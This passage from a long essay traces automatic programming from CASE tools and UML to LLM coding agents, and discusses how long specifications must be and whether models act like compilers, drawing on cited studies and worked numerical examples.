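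Vendors of CASE tools promised that teams would maintain the diagrams and never have to touch the code. Many customers bought the tools but didn't use them. Chris Kemerer, in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992), cites research which found that a year after their introduction, 70% of the tools were never used. Kemerer attributed this to firms underestimating how long people would take to learn them.

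The idea returned with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a 1997 standard set of diagrams for describing software. In 2001 the industry body behind UML began promoting *Model Driven Architecture*. An engineer would draw a model that didn't depend on any particular operating system or database, and tools would turn it into code for whichever ones the customer had.

This worked for structure. From a box labelled "Invoice" with five fields, a tool can write a class, a database table and an entry form. But the box says nothing about behavior. Suppose the firm charges 1% of the remaining amount for each full month an invoice is overdue, unless the customer disputes it. In code the rule takes three lines:

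```
fee = 0
if not disputed:
    fee = 0.01 * amount_remaining * full_months_overdue
```

To generate the same code from a UML activity diagram, somebody has to draw a starting point, a diamond for the question about disputes, an arrow for each answer, boxes for the two values of the fee and an end point. The formula goes into one of the boxes as text. The diagram then contains every detail of the code, but it takes up more space and is harder to search or compare with an earlier version. A model complete enough to generate the whole program had usually become a program in a less convenient language.

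Most teams therefore drew the structure and typed the behavior into the generated files. Say a developer adds the fee rule by hand, and a colleague later adds a currency field to the diagram and runs the generator again. The tool overwrites the file, and the fee rule is lost. If the colleague adds the currency field to the code instead, the rule survives, but the diagram no longer matches the program. After a few such changes nobody trusts the diagram, and the code becomes the *source of truth*, the artefact that people edit and derive the others from.

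Toolmakers tried several remedies for this problem. Some generators did not overwrite marked regions of a file. Others put generated and handwritten code in separate files, which worked well until a change to the model broke the connection between them. "Round-trip" tools read the edited code and updated the diagram, but they could do little with code that had no counterpart in the notation. FORTRAN users never had this problem, because they corrected the source statement and compiled again, and had no reason to edit the machine instructions.

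Model-driven generation succeeded in some fields. Engineers who design controllers for cars and aircraft draw them in Simulink, where each block stands for a mathematical operation such as adding two signals or integrating one over time. Tools then generate the controller's code from the drawing. Control engineers were drawing diagrams like these long before they had software for it, and the blocks have an exact meaning. Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, in *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (2014), surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more. They concluded that the approach might be more widespread than most people believed, but that developers used it to generate key parts of systems and rarely whole ones.

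### Low-code platforms

Low-code platforms, which spread in the 2010s, let a user place fields and buttons on a form, link them to tables and attach rules, mostly without typing code. According to O'Reilly, the promise is that "anyone can create simple computer programs using templates", and the industry is worth billions of dollars. The platform handles much of the other work in a small business application, such as user accounts, storage, and versions for phones and desktop computers.

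This is close to what CREATE and NOMAD (the system Scholastic used) offered in 1981, with better screens. The division of labor also looks similar, with office staff building forms and approval processes while professional developers build the larger applications and connect them to a company's other systems. O'Reilly expected programmers to keep their jobs but see their roles change, and noted that somebody has to write the code the platforms run on. O'Reilly is a publisher whose readers are largely programmers, but the experience with 4GLs also supports its forecast.

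### What reviewers in the 1980s made of it

Parnas (1985), a computer scientist, asked whether anyone could write reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed American shield against nuclear missiles. Supporters hoped that automatic programming would help. Parnas replied that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". The oldest paper on the subject that he knew, from the 1940s, used the term for what people later called an assembler.

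Parnas backed this up with a dilemma. If a specification describes an algorithm, writing it is already programming. If it doesn't, a machine can still turn it into a program, but the program will usually be "woefully inefficient". SQL is a good answer to the second half. The Vermont query doesn't describe an algorithm, and Plan 1 is about as efficient as anything a programmer would write. But SQL's optimiser only has to choose among ways of reading and combining tables, whereas Parnas was talking about software in general, particularly systems with strict deadlines. He also pointed out that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for missile defense, a problem that better languages don't solve.

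In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) says that besides a compiler, an automatic programming system needs a way of acquiring the specification, a way of determining that it is what the user intended, and a way of turning it, with a person's help, into something a compiler can handle. The SQL optimiser does the work of the compiler and most of the last step, but it doesn't help an owner who wrote `issued` and meant `due`.

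Rich and Waters began their review, first published in 1988 and later expanded, with the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming, in which a user who knows only the business writes a brief request and a system that knows only programming returns an efficient program. They argued that this couldn't work even between people. A brief request works only if the listener knows enough to fill in what it leaves out. In their example, a manager who wants a new accounting system gives a vague request to an accounting expert, who writes detailed requirements. A systems analyst turns these into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Knowledge of accounting decreases along this chain and knowledge of programming increases, but someone who knows nothing about programming never talks to someone who knows nothing about accounting.

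Barstow reached a similar view in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* by building a system to write programs that interpret measurements from oil wells. He found that knowledge of the field mattered at least as much as knowledge of programming. Since no system of the time could be an expert in every field, Rich and Waters thought that toolmakers had to give up one of three goals: serving people who weren't programmers, being general, or being fully automatic.

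Rich and Waters also denied that a request could ever be complete. One can easily specify that a cash machine customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount. But a complete request would also have to cover every screen, how to protect the passwords from fraud inside the bank, and the right response to each possible failure of the card, the machine, the phone line and the central computer. People get by because they trust the programmer to make sensible assumptions. Rich and Waters wanted automatic systems to do the same and to explain their assumptions.

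In 1992 they wrote that conversing in natural language was far beyond what machines could do, but language models now do it routinely. The argument about incomplete requests doesn't depend on that limitation.

The history up to that point suggests a rough rule. Tools succeeded when they covered a narrow kind of work and their notation had a fixed meaning, as with database queries or control diagrams, and tools that promised to replace programming in general disappointed people. The rule has exceptions on both sides:

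- Spreadsheets have a fixed meaning but aren't narrow. People use them for budgets, laboratory results and wedding seating plans.
- FORTRAN and COBOL covered very broad fields and succeeded, although their compilers left the choice of method to the programmer.
- New Jersey's system did a narrow job of a familiar kind, and it failed on speed.
- Parnas mentions a program that worked out configurations for VAX computers, which everyone in the 1980s cited as a triumph of rule-based artificial intelligence. Its task was narrow and people did use it, but he had read that it became a "maintenance nightmare".

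Perhaps a specification with a fixed meaning let people leave the choice of method to a tool, and a narrow field made it much easier to build a tool that chose well. Neither was enough if the result was too slow or too hard to change.

### How many programmers there were

American figures for the start of this period are poor because the census did not list programmers as a separate occupation until 1970. The US Census Bureau counted about 450,000 people in information technology occupations in 1970 and 4.6 million in 2014. These totals include jobs such as computer support as well as programming.

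The Bureau of Labor Statistics has narrower figures for later years, and they show how much the titles changed:

| Occupation in the United States | Jobs in 2000 | Jobs in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 585,000 | 147,000 |
| Software engineers (from 2010, "software developers") | 697,000 | 1,595,000 |
| Both together | 1,282,000 | 1,742,000 |

The three-quarters fall in the first row overstates the decline in programming, because the bureau counts developers separately. It defines developers as people who design software and programmers as people who mainly turn designs into code, which resembles the old division between planners and coders. Some of the fall probably reflects a real loss of coding-only jobs, and the bureau has also pointed to firms hiring programmers in countries with lower wages. Some of it is relabelling, since an employer can give the same person either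 title. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The combined row is a safer measure, though the bureau also redrew the categories it covers between the two dates.

The official counts also leave out most people who programmed but did not have it as their occupation. *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) projected that by 2012 about 55 million Americans would be using spreadsheets or databases at work, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Many of the 55 million would only have entered or read data. But about 13 million workers would have said they did some programming, several times the number of professional programmers.

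So the tools of these decades did not reduce the number of programming jobs overall. Whether they increased it is much harder to tell. When a language cuts the work on each program to a quarter, as the Service Bureau Corporation's figures suggested for FORTRAN, the total work grows only if people want more than four times as many programs. Rich and Waters wrote of software's "extreme elasticity of demand" and predicted that people would use any savings to build applications that were "enormous rather than merely huge". Clarke, a consultant who has written a history of software generations, adds that languages like COBOL demanded less skill than assembly language, which would have let more people into the trade.

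But the price of computers fell enormously over the same years, and personal computers and then the internet created markets for new kinds of software. Employment might have grown just as fast with worse languages, or faster, because each program would have needed more people. We can't observe how employment in the United States would have grown without SQL. National totals also don't show what happened to individuals. A coder whose employer no longer needed anyone to translate formulas by hand may or may not have found one of the new jobs.

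## Can a specification be shorter than the program it describes?

FORTRAN and SQL gave people shorter notations with fixed meanings. Language models also accept ordinary English, so a person can write a page of it and leave the remaining details to the model. Many programmers doubt that this can work for serious software, because they think a text that specifies everything a program must do has to be about as long and as formal as the program itself.

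### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, is the best-known version of this argument. It responded to proposals for machines that would take instructions in their users' native languages. Proponents reasoned that if the machine did more of the work, people would do less. Dijkstra objected that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating is also work, and changing the interface can add work for both sides.

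In *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, Vivek Haldar divides this extra work into four parts: stating the intention, interpreting it, verifying that the meaning got across, and resolving ambiguities. Suppose a shop owner writes "10% off orders over $100, and free shipping". Writing that takes almost no effort, but the reader has to decide whether shipping is free on every order or only on the large ones, and whether a $105 order still counts as large after the discount reduces it to $94.50. The owner then has to find out which reading the program follows. The rule would be harder to write in a programming language, but it would have only one meaning.

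Dijkstra also argued from the history of mathematics. Greek mathematics got stuck, in his account, because it remained verbal and pictorial. Euclid put one result roughly like this: if you cut a line in two, the square on the whole line equals the squares on the two pieces plus twice the rectangle that the pieces form. In symbols it is

(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².

The symbols are shorter, and people can calculate with them. A pupil who knows the rules can multiply a² + 2ab + b² by (a + b) and get a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³ without drawing a cube. Dijkstra called formal notation a privilege because it lets schoolchildren do what once took genius.

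The essay *dijkstra coding agents and natural language programming* treats the power of formal languages to rule out nonsense as Dijkstra's main point, and ambiguity as a secondary one. Dijkstra described native languages as easy to use for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". A formal language has rules about which steps are legal, so it can exclude a lot of nonsense before anyone discusses whether the result is good. Many compilers, for example, reject code that adds a date to a price, but "Add the due date to the total" is a grammatical English sentence, and a tired reader might miss the mistake.

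This is a good argument for having formal notation somewhere in the process, but a weaker one for making the person who wants the program write it. In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, Brooker (2025) replies that almost all programs have started as natural-language requests from customers and managers. Programmers could work from these requests because they shared a lot of context with the people making them and could talk to them. For example, a programmer who hears "daily average" can ask whether the customer wants the mean or the median.

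Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as hard to make as to use. Such machines now exist, but people still dispute how hard they are to use. In *On Natural Language Programming*, Syme (2025) thinks well-written natural language is already enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people.

### The Symphony specification

Gabriella Gonzalez argued Dijkstra's side in March 2026 on the blog Haskell for all, using a specification that OpenAI had published for a program named Symphony. Symphony connects a project's list of open tasks to coding agents (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI launches Symphony for coding agent workflows*). It gives each task an agent with its own workspace and restarts agents that stall. OpenAI invited readers to have their favorite coding agent build the program from the specification in any programming language.

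Gonzalez thought the document was code in thin disguise. It listed the fields of the program's records with their types, as a database schema does. It included pseudocode for starting the service, and a summary of settings that was redundant on purpose, to help coding agents. It also contained formulas, such as this one for how many milliseconds to wait before retrying a failed task:

delay = min(10,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, 300,000)

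Here n is the number of the attempt and 300,000 is the default maximum in milliseconds. The waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and 300 seconds after that. The same rule in English is "Wait ten seconds after the first failure, double the wait after each further failure, and never wait more than five minutes." This sentence is as precise as the formula and contains the same decisions, but it is longer.

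The specification saved space by leaving some details to the implementation. For example, it describes the timer field in each retry record only as a "runtime-specific timer reference", so each implementation can use whatever timers its language offers. In total, the specification was about a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation, which is written in Elixir.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when prompted. The program then ran without error messages, but it made no progress on a ticket whose only task was to create a blank repository.

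This was one trial with one agent in early 2026, in Haskell, which relatively few programmers use, so it is weak evidence about what later models can do. Gonzalez answers the objection about Haskell by saying that an agent that struggles with it can't generalise reliably beyond its training data. That may be true, but it would be a limit of the agent, and the same text might be enough for a better one.

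OpenAI reported a very different result the next month. In *Спецификација со отворен код за оркестрација на Codex* (the Macedonian edition of the company's announcement), Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write that OpenAI's agent, Codex, built the Elixir version from a single prompt. They then had it implement the specification in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and it succeeded in all five. They don't say what counted as success, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome. They also kept revising the specification, so Gonzalez may have used a worse draft.

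The OpenAI team used the extra versions to look for ambiguities in the specification. If the Go and Rust programs respond differently to the same input, the specification probably doesn't define that behavior, or one of the programs has a bug. Agreement among the versions is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because the same model wrote them all.

Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a test suite, yet the vast majority of YAML libraries don't fully conform to it, so detail doesn't guarantee a correct implementation. But people wrote most of those libraries, and the test suite can identify their mistakes only because the specification defines the correct results. The example is therefore little evidence of how long a specification has to be, though it is a reason not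 to expect every implementer, human or machine, to follow a long one.

Even if every line of the Symphony document is as dense as code, writing a sixth as many lines could save a lot of work. Suppose a line of code takes one unit of effort to write, and a line of specification takes three because it contains more decisions. Writing six lines of code by hand takes 6 units, and writing the matching line of specification takes 3. If somebody then spends half a unit checking and repairing each generated line, the total is 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, which saves nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why Gonzalez and OpenAI could both be right about their own experience. OpenAI also got six programs out of one text, which spreads the effort of writing it across all six.

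### How much can good defaults leave out?

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Wayne considers a specification sufficient if any good-faith implementation would satisfy the person asking for the program. A short specification can pass this test when the choices it leaves out don't matter, or when the implementer will probably make them acceptably.

Programmers already rely on descriptions much shorter than the code they describe. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that they rarely audit a library's code before using it. They read a short introduction and a few function signatures, and assume the rest. When a programmer gives a language model a short description, the model has to guess the rest of what the programmer wants.

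Fang-Pen Lin, in *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why*, uses information theory to argue against short specifications. "Build me a login page" fits a huge number of pages. Asking for a blue button rules out many of them but leaves the shade open. Claude Shannon proved that information can be compressed only so far without losing some of it, so in Lin's view the details have to come from somewhere. Lin grants that conventions act as a kind of compression, as in a request for a page "like Stripe checkout", but anyone who wants something unconventional still has to state it.

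Shannon's formula also gives the size of the saving. Imagine a program with 40 choices that matter, each between two options. If the reader has no idea which option the user wants, the user has to supply 40 bits, or 40 yes-or-no answers. If the reader's default is right with probability p, each choice carries only

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At p = 0.95, each choice carries about 0.29 bits, so all 40 carry about 11.5 bits. At p = 0.99, they carry about 3.2 bits. The user only has to name the exceptions to the defaults, because the rest of the information is already in the reader's head or in the model. At p = 0.95, there are two exceptions on average.

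To name the exceptions, though, the user has to know what the reader will assume. A user who doesn't know can leave the choices unstated and hope, or state as many as possible. The chance that all 40 come out right is p raised to the number of unstated choices:

| Choices stated | Each default right | All 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 13% |
| 30 | 95% | 60% |
| none | 99% | 67% |
| 30 | 99% | 90% |

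Raising the accuracy of the defaults from 95% to 99% helps slightly more here than writing down three-quarters of the choices. If models keep getting better at guessing, specifications could get much shorter. But a two-thirds success rate is poor for a program that people depend on, and large programs involve far more than 40 choices.

The table assumes that errors in the defaults are independent, which is unlikely. A model that wrongly assumes the user is European may get the date format, currency and decimal separator wrong together. When errors cluster like this, more programs are free of them. If 40 defaults are each right 95% of the time, the share of programs with all 40 right could be anywhere from zero, if every program has exactly two errors, to 95%, if the errors always occur together.

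Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents built 50 websites, each tested on about 16 tasks, such as whether the price changes when a shopper picks another version of a product. After three rounds of corrections, the best setup passed 90% of the tasks, weighted by difficulty. If failures had been independent, about 19% of the sites would have passed every task, but 52% did. Clustering probably makes the table too pessimistic as well.

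It also treats all defaults as equally good. Suppose 30 of them are right 99% of the time and the other ten only 80%. If the specification states none of the choices, all 40 come out right in 8% of cases. Stating just the ten risky ones raises this to 74%, which is higher than the figure for stating 30 choices in the second row of the table. A short specification can therefore work well if its author knows where the reader is likely to go wrong, and programmers learn much of that from past mistakes.

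### How models handle incomplete requests

Measurements of real defaults are less encouraging than 95%, although most come from older models. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left half of a task's requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the model met them anyway. In 41% of cases, it met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

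The share was 71% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 23% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The jobs in this study produced text, but programs also contain many conditional requirements, such as what to do when a customer disputes an invoice.

A model's defaults also change between versions. When the researchers compared successive versions of the same models, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A short prompt leaves the model to fill in the rest of the specification, so a new version can break an application even if nobody has changed the prompt.

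As the researchers added requirements to a prompt, the models' accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19%. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports a similar effect in code, identifying 47 programming problems on which a less precise prompt consistently improved the result. Vagueness is still not a good policy. The same paper cites a finding that about 44% of the problem descriptions in benchmarks contain ambiguities worth repairing.

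*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what a request leaves out. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply got lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge those customers twice.

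Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 64 tasks with five requirements each. The user's request covers at most two of the five, and an agent can discover the others from the project's code and records or by running experiments. Eight leading models completed 61–83% of the tasks at the first attempt when given the full specification, but 3–28% when given only the user's request. In these tests, the models were told to treat the request as evidence of what the user needs. When told to treat it as the complete specification instead, they met even fewer of the requirements.

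In an audit of 100 failed attempts, 72 failed because of how the agents used the evidence. In 21 of those, the agent's own test run printed the violation, but the agent still hadn't fixed it after four submissions.

The researchers built these tasks around gaps, so the scores don't show how often ordinary requests fail. To study ordinary requests, they examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first request omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project's files. Gonzalez wrote that coding agents can't reliably supply missing detail because they "are not mind readers", but that reason doesn't apply to these requirements. Stronger models released since the study may be better at inferring them.

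An agent has to guess the other half or ask about it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software problems to leave out important details. Agents could question a simulated user who had the full report, but they almost never did unless instructed to. Requiring them to ask raised the success rate by as much as 74% compared with not asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report. When the models could decide for themselves whether to ask, only two of the six could tell a vague report from a complete one with any accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and its predecessor 84%.

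Every answer to an agent's question is another piece of specification that the user has to supply, so asking more questions isn't a complete solution. If an agent asked about all 40 choices, the user would end up giving it the long specification one answer at a time. Fang and colleagues, whose test of GPT-5.5 was described earlier, measured this trade-off. GPT-5.5 missed most of the listed questions, but 59% of the questions it asked were on the list. An older method asks a question whenever several programs written from the same request behave differently. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, this method found 37% of the listed questions, but about six of every seven questions it asked were unnecessary, so a busy user would probably turn it off.

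Most of these experiments create gaps artificially. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of whether agents ask clarifying questions, has a language model rewrite clear problems by removing the goal, omitting constraints or substituting vague words. Real requests may be easier to work from. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with naturally vague ones, the natural ones more often contained error messages, code and steps to reproduce the problem.

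### Why people learn what they want from a working version

The simulated users in most of these tests know every requirement and can answer any question about it, which real users often can't do. Brooker (2026) writes in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* that projects very rarely start with all their requirements known, and that discovering them is commonly a goal of development. Haldar makes the same point about business software and social media apps, where people often find out what "correct" means while building, testing and releasing the product.

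People recognise a mistake more easily than they can list the rules that would prevent it. A shop owner who sees a sold-out product go into the cart knows at once that this is wrong, but may never have thought to write a rule against it. Rules also combine in ways that are hard to foresee. An owner who wrote "10% off orders over $100, and free shipping" may first notice the problem when a customer complains about paying for delivery on a $105 order, which the discount had reduced to $94.50.

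Sometimes the user doesn't have the necessary facts. The owner who asked for payments to be tried again didn't know that the first attempts had gone through, so writing the request more carefully wouldn't have added that fact. Customers may also start using a program in a way nobody planned, and then want something different from it.

A working version makes it easier to name exceptions, because the user can see what the reader assumed instead of guessing. If a program involves 40 choices and the defaults are right 95% of the time, about two will be wrong, and the user can point those out instead of stating all 40 in advance. With coding agents, these early versions take little effort to produce. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that they routinely give agents exploratory tasks and throw away the results they don't like, though they still prefer to work directly with an agent on ambiguous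 problems.

In the website experiment, the agents started from a request of a sentence or so, such as one for a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts. They scored 9–18 points lower in the first round than the same models did with a full requirements document, but 9–27 points higher after three rounds of feedback. The comparison is uneven, because the agents with the full document had only one attempt. The feedback also came from software that tested each site against criteria drawn from the full document, so it detected faults that a real user might miss. Still, Wang and colleagues show that a short request plus corrections can replace a long document when somebody notices what is wrong.

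The corrections are also part of the specification, and after many rounds they may add up to a long text. Brooker recommends writing them into a document that people keep and revise, and deriving the code from it. If they exist only in an old conversation, an agent that rebuilds the program later may repeat the same mistakes.

Correction works much less well when a fault is hard to see, and Brooker acknowledges that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that after four submissions with feedback, the leading models reached 87% of their full-specification score on software tasks but only 57% on research tasks, which involved things like choosing the right ranges and controls for an experiment. A broken software requirement tends to show up when the program runs, whereas an experiment without the right control runs normally and produces a result, as does a program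 that calculates an invoice total from the wrong date.

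## Is a language model a new level of abstraction, as compilers were?

Programmers almost never read the machine code that a compiler produces. If a language model is a compiler for English, they could stop reading Python and Java too, and the English text would become the program. Otherwise, somebody still has to read the code or find another way to determine what it does.

### The case for the analogy

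A C++ compiler translates a high-level language into assembly language, and a language model translates English into a high-level language. Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* made this comparison when Copilot, an early AI coding tool, was still new. Copilot had solved half of a set of introductory programming exercises from the problem description alone, and 60% of the rest after people changed only the description, for a total of 80%. Developers also tended to treat such tools like compilers. When the output was wrong, they reworded the prompt or wrote the code themselves rather than debug the generated code. Haldar expected models to eventually become as reliable as compilers.

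People needed time to trust compilers too. Anil Dash, in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026), remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code their compilers produced, then gradually stopped. A few specialists still tune assembly by hand, for instance to improve performance on a games console. Dash thinks the same may happen to today's languages. Teams would write specifications, supply context and run tests, but never inspect the code.

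Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, adds that experienced programmers objected to compilers because they feared losing efficiency, control and status, as FORTRAN's reception showed. In a 1965 briefing for managers, Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat COBOL's output, but asked how many such programmers the average installation had, or needed. Managers could now ask the same about expert Python programmers.

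At a conference in May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, put AI in the same line of tools as assemblers and compilers. According to *Torvalds on AI*, he gets angry when people boast that AI writes 99% of their code, because compilers already wrote 100% of it. But he thinks people still have to understand the system underneath.

The early resistance to compilers is weak evidence by itself, because many customers also left their CASE tools unused, and those tools never took over as compilers did. The main objection to FORTRAN, that its code would be slow, was also easier to settle, because anyone could time the code. Today's critics worry that the program may not be the one the person meant, and timing it can't settle that. Dash allows for this by asking for tests of the generated code, including tests by people, with a named person accountable for them. C programmers test their programs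 too, but few do it to check whether the compiler translated the source correctly.

### Precision and vagueness

Critics of the analogy often cite Dijkstra's 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*. Dijkstra thought the effort of designing a program need not grow with the square of its length, because abstraction lets a short piece of reasoning cover countless cases. He added that abstraction should give programmers a new level "in which one can be absolutely precise", rather than make a program's meaning vaguer.

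SQL's `SUM` saves programmers effort because its definition is precise. Anybody who knows the definition can use it on any table of invoices without reading the loop inside. If `SUM` occasionally left out part-paid invoices, a careful programmer would have to read that loop every time.

Seemann (2026), in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, turns Dijkstra's remark into a test. The translation from a higher level to a lower one must at least be well-defined and deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A language model fails both parts of this test, because there is no definition of which code an English sentence stands for, and the same prompt often gives different programs. Using a distinction from Rich Hickey, who designed the programming language Clojure, Seemann calls a compiler a tool, which people can predict once they have mastered it, and a language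 model automation, which they have to trust.

Seemann concedes that older levels of abstraction have gaps too, and C has some well-known ones. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an employee of the security firm Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function into Python. The function adds 1 to an integer, and all three translations return `n + 1`. On most computers, the largest ordinary C integer is 2,147,483,647. Given that number, the Python function returns 2,147,483,648, but the C function has no defined result and might return a negative number or crash.

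Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning. But by C's rules the Python version is correct, because it matches the C function wherever C defines a result, and C allows anything elsewhere. The translation could still break the program if another part relies on what one compiler does with that number. Switching to a different C compiler could break such a program too.

A compiler also preserves only the aspects of a program's behavior that its language defines. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the password is, or an attacker can work out the password from the timing. Most languages offer no way to state this requirement, and until recently programmers had to write assembly language to enforce it.

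But a C programmer can look up what C's definition leaves open, while nobody can look up how a model will interpret "last month's unpaid invoices". Even the layout of a request can affect the result, whereas an extra blank line in a C program doesn't change what the program computes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning produced a median spread of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy across the tested tasks.

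### Four properties that people run together

When people call something a compiler or a level of abstraction, they may have any of four properties in mind: an input with a defined meaning, repeatable output, pieces that combine predictably, and a source that people keep and edit. A tool can have some of these without the others.

| | C compiler | SQL optimiser | Human contractor | Coding agent |
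|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input have a defined meaning? | Yes, with known gaps | Yes | Only in part | Only in part |
| Does the same input give the same output? | Usually, with the same version and settings | The same answer, but the plan can change | No | No |
| Do the pieces combine predictably? | Yes | Yes | The code does, but the requests may not | The code does, but the requests may not |
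| What do people keep and edit? | The C source | The query | Usually the code | Usually the code |

Two requests that are clear separately can be ambiguous when combined. Suppose a shop owner asks for two features, "show prices with tax" and "sort products by price". The shop sells a $100 book with no tax and a $95 lamp with 10% tax. If the program sorts by the price before tax, the lamp comes first. If it sorts by the price on the screen, the book comes first, because the lamp costs $104.50 with tax. In SQL, the person writing the query has to name the column to sort by, so they have to choose between the two prices.

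The contractor's column is based partly on an experiment by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, reported in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (2009). They invited 81 Norwegian consultancies to bid for a web-based system to keep track of research studies. Of the 35 that replied, four built the system independently from the same requirements. For each measure, the researchers divided the mean by the standard deviation, so a high score meant the four companies' results were similar. Scores were high for usability but low for reliability and maintainability. The researchers had picked companies with very different bids, which probably made the results differ more. All four systems had nonetheless been in use for two years when the paper came out.

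### Would a model with fixed output be a compiler?

Much of the argument has been about repeatability. *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, by the software writer Martin Fowler, contrasts a Fortran function, which has the same bugs every time it is compiled, with a stored prompt, which may produce code that behaves differently each time.

Coding agents can produce different results when they repeat the same task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent setups ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. A setup's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to make a model always pick the most likely next word. Users of several popular agents can't turn the variation off. *Frontier Coding Agents Use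 Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode offer no fixed seed, the number that would make a program's random choices repeat.

Making a language model always give the same output would solve much less than it seems to. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* describes a hypothetical compiler that picks registers at random. It would produce a different file each time, but every file would do what the source code requires. A model could instead return the same program every time and always treat "last month's" invoices as those due last month. The firm's owner, who meant invoices issued last month, would then get a result of $500 every time instead of $1,500.

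In symbols, let G be the set of programs that a generator might return for a request, and let A be the set that would satisfy the person asking. The output is repeatable if G has only one member. It is satisfactory if

G ⊆ A,

that is, if every program in G is also in A. Neither condition implies the other. The random compiler has an enormous G that lies entirely inside A. The due-date model has a G with one member, and that member is outside A.

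A compiler is supposed to produce only programs that behave as the language definition requires. The programmer's job is to write source code for which any such program is acceptable. An English request comes with no such definition, and it usually permits some programs that the person would reject. Even a model that never made an ordinary coding mistake would have to choose among the permitted programs.

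Making a model more repeatable can hide its misreadings. When Richter and Papadakis lowered GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of cases in which all ten programs agreed but were wrong rose from 10.3% to 15.1% on short exercises and from 30.1% to 38.5% on contest problems. Human programmers can also repeat one another's mistakes. Anda and colleagues mention an experiment in which 27 students each wrote the same small program, and some made the same logical errors.

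Steven Sklar used to regard varying output as a severe limitation, but argues in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) that only the result has to be exact, since many different programs can produce it. That is right if every program the agent is likely to write is acceptable. Sklar also recommends having agents build tested tools for recurring jobs and call them, so that the same operation runs every time.

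The invoice example shows why that advice is sensible. Suppose the owner asks an agent afresh each month for "last month's unpaid invoices". In December the agent selects invoices by issue date and reports $1,500 for invoices A, B and D. In January it selects them by due date. A, B and D were all due in December, so if they are still unpaid, the agent counts the same $1,500 again. Invoice C, issued in October and due in November, appears in neither report. Either reading would have been defensible if the agent had used it every month.

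In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar answers the complaint about repeatability by arguing that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. One of his examples is garbage collection, in which a program's memory manager reclaims unused memory at unpredictable times. But however much its timing varies, a garbage collector must meet a fixed guarantee that it never discards data the program still needs. For generated code, Haldar relies on clear specifications, tests and human review, which help only as far as they catch errors.

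Suppose each attempt by an agent is right 80% of the time, and the tests accept every right program and reject 90% of wrong ones. If the agent tries again until a program passes, the share of accepted programs that are right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98%.

If the tests reject only half of the wrong programs, the share is 89%. If the agent misread the request and based the tests on that misreading, they won't reject any programs with the same mistake.

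### What people edit after they find a fault

When a C program goes wrong, programmers correct the source and compile again, as FORTRAN's users did. They can delete the compiled file because they can always make another from the source. Avik Das (2025) points out that people who program with language models usually keep the generated code instead, and change it a little with each later request. Das compares this to storing a compiler's binary output and editing it.

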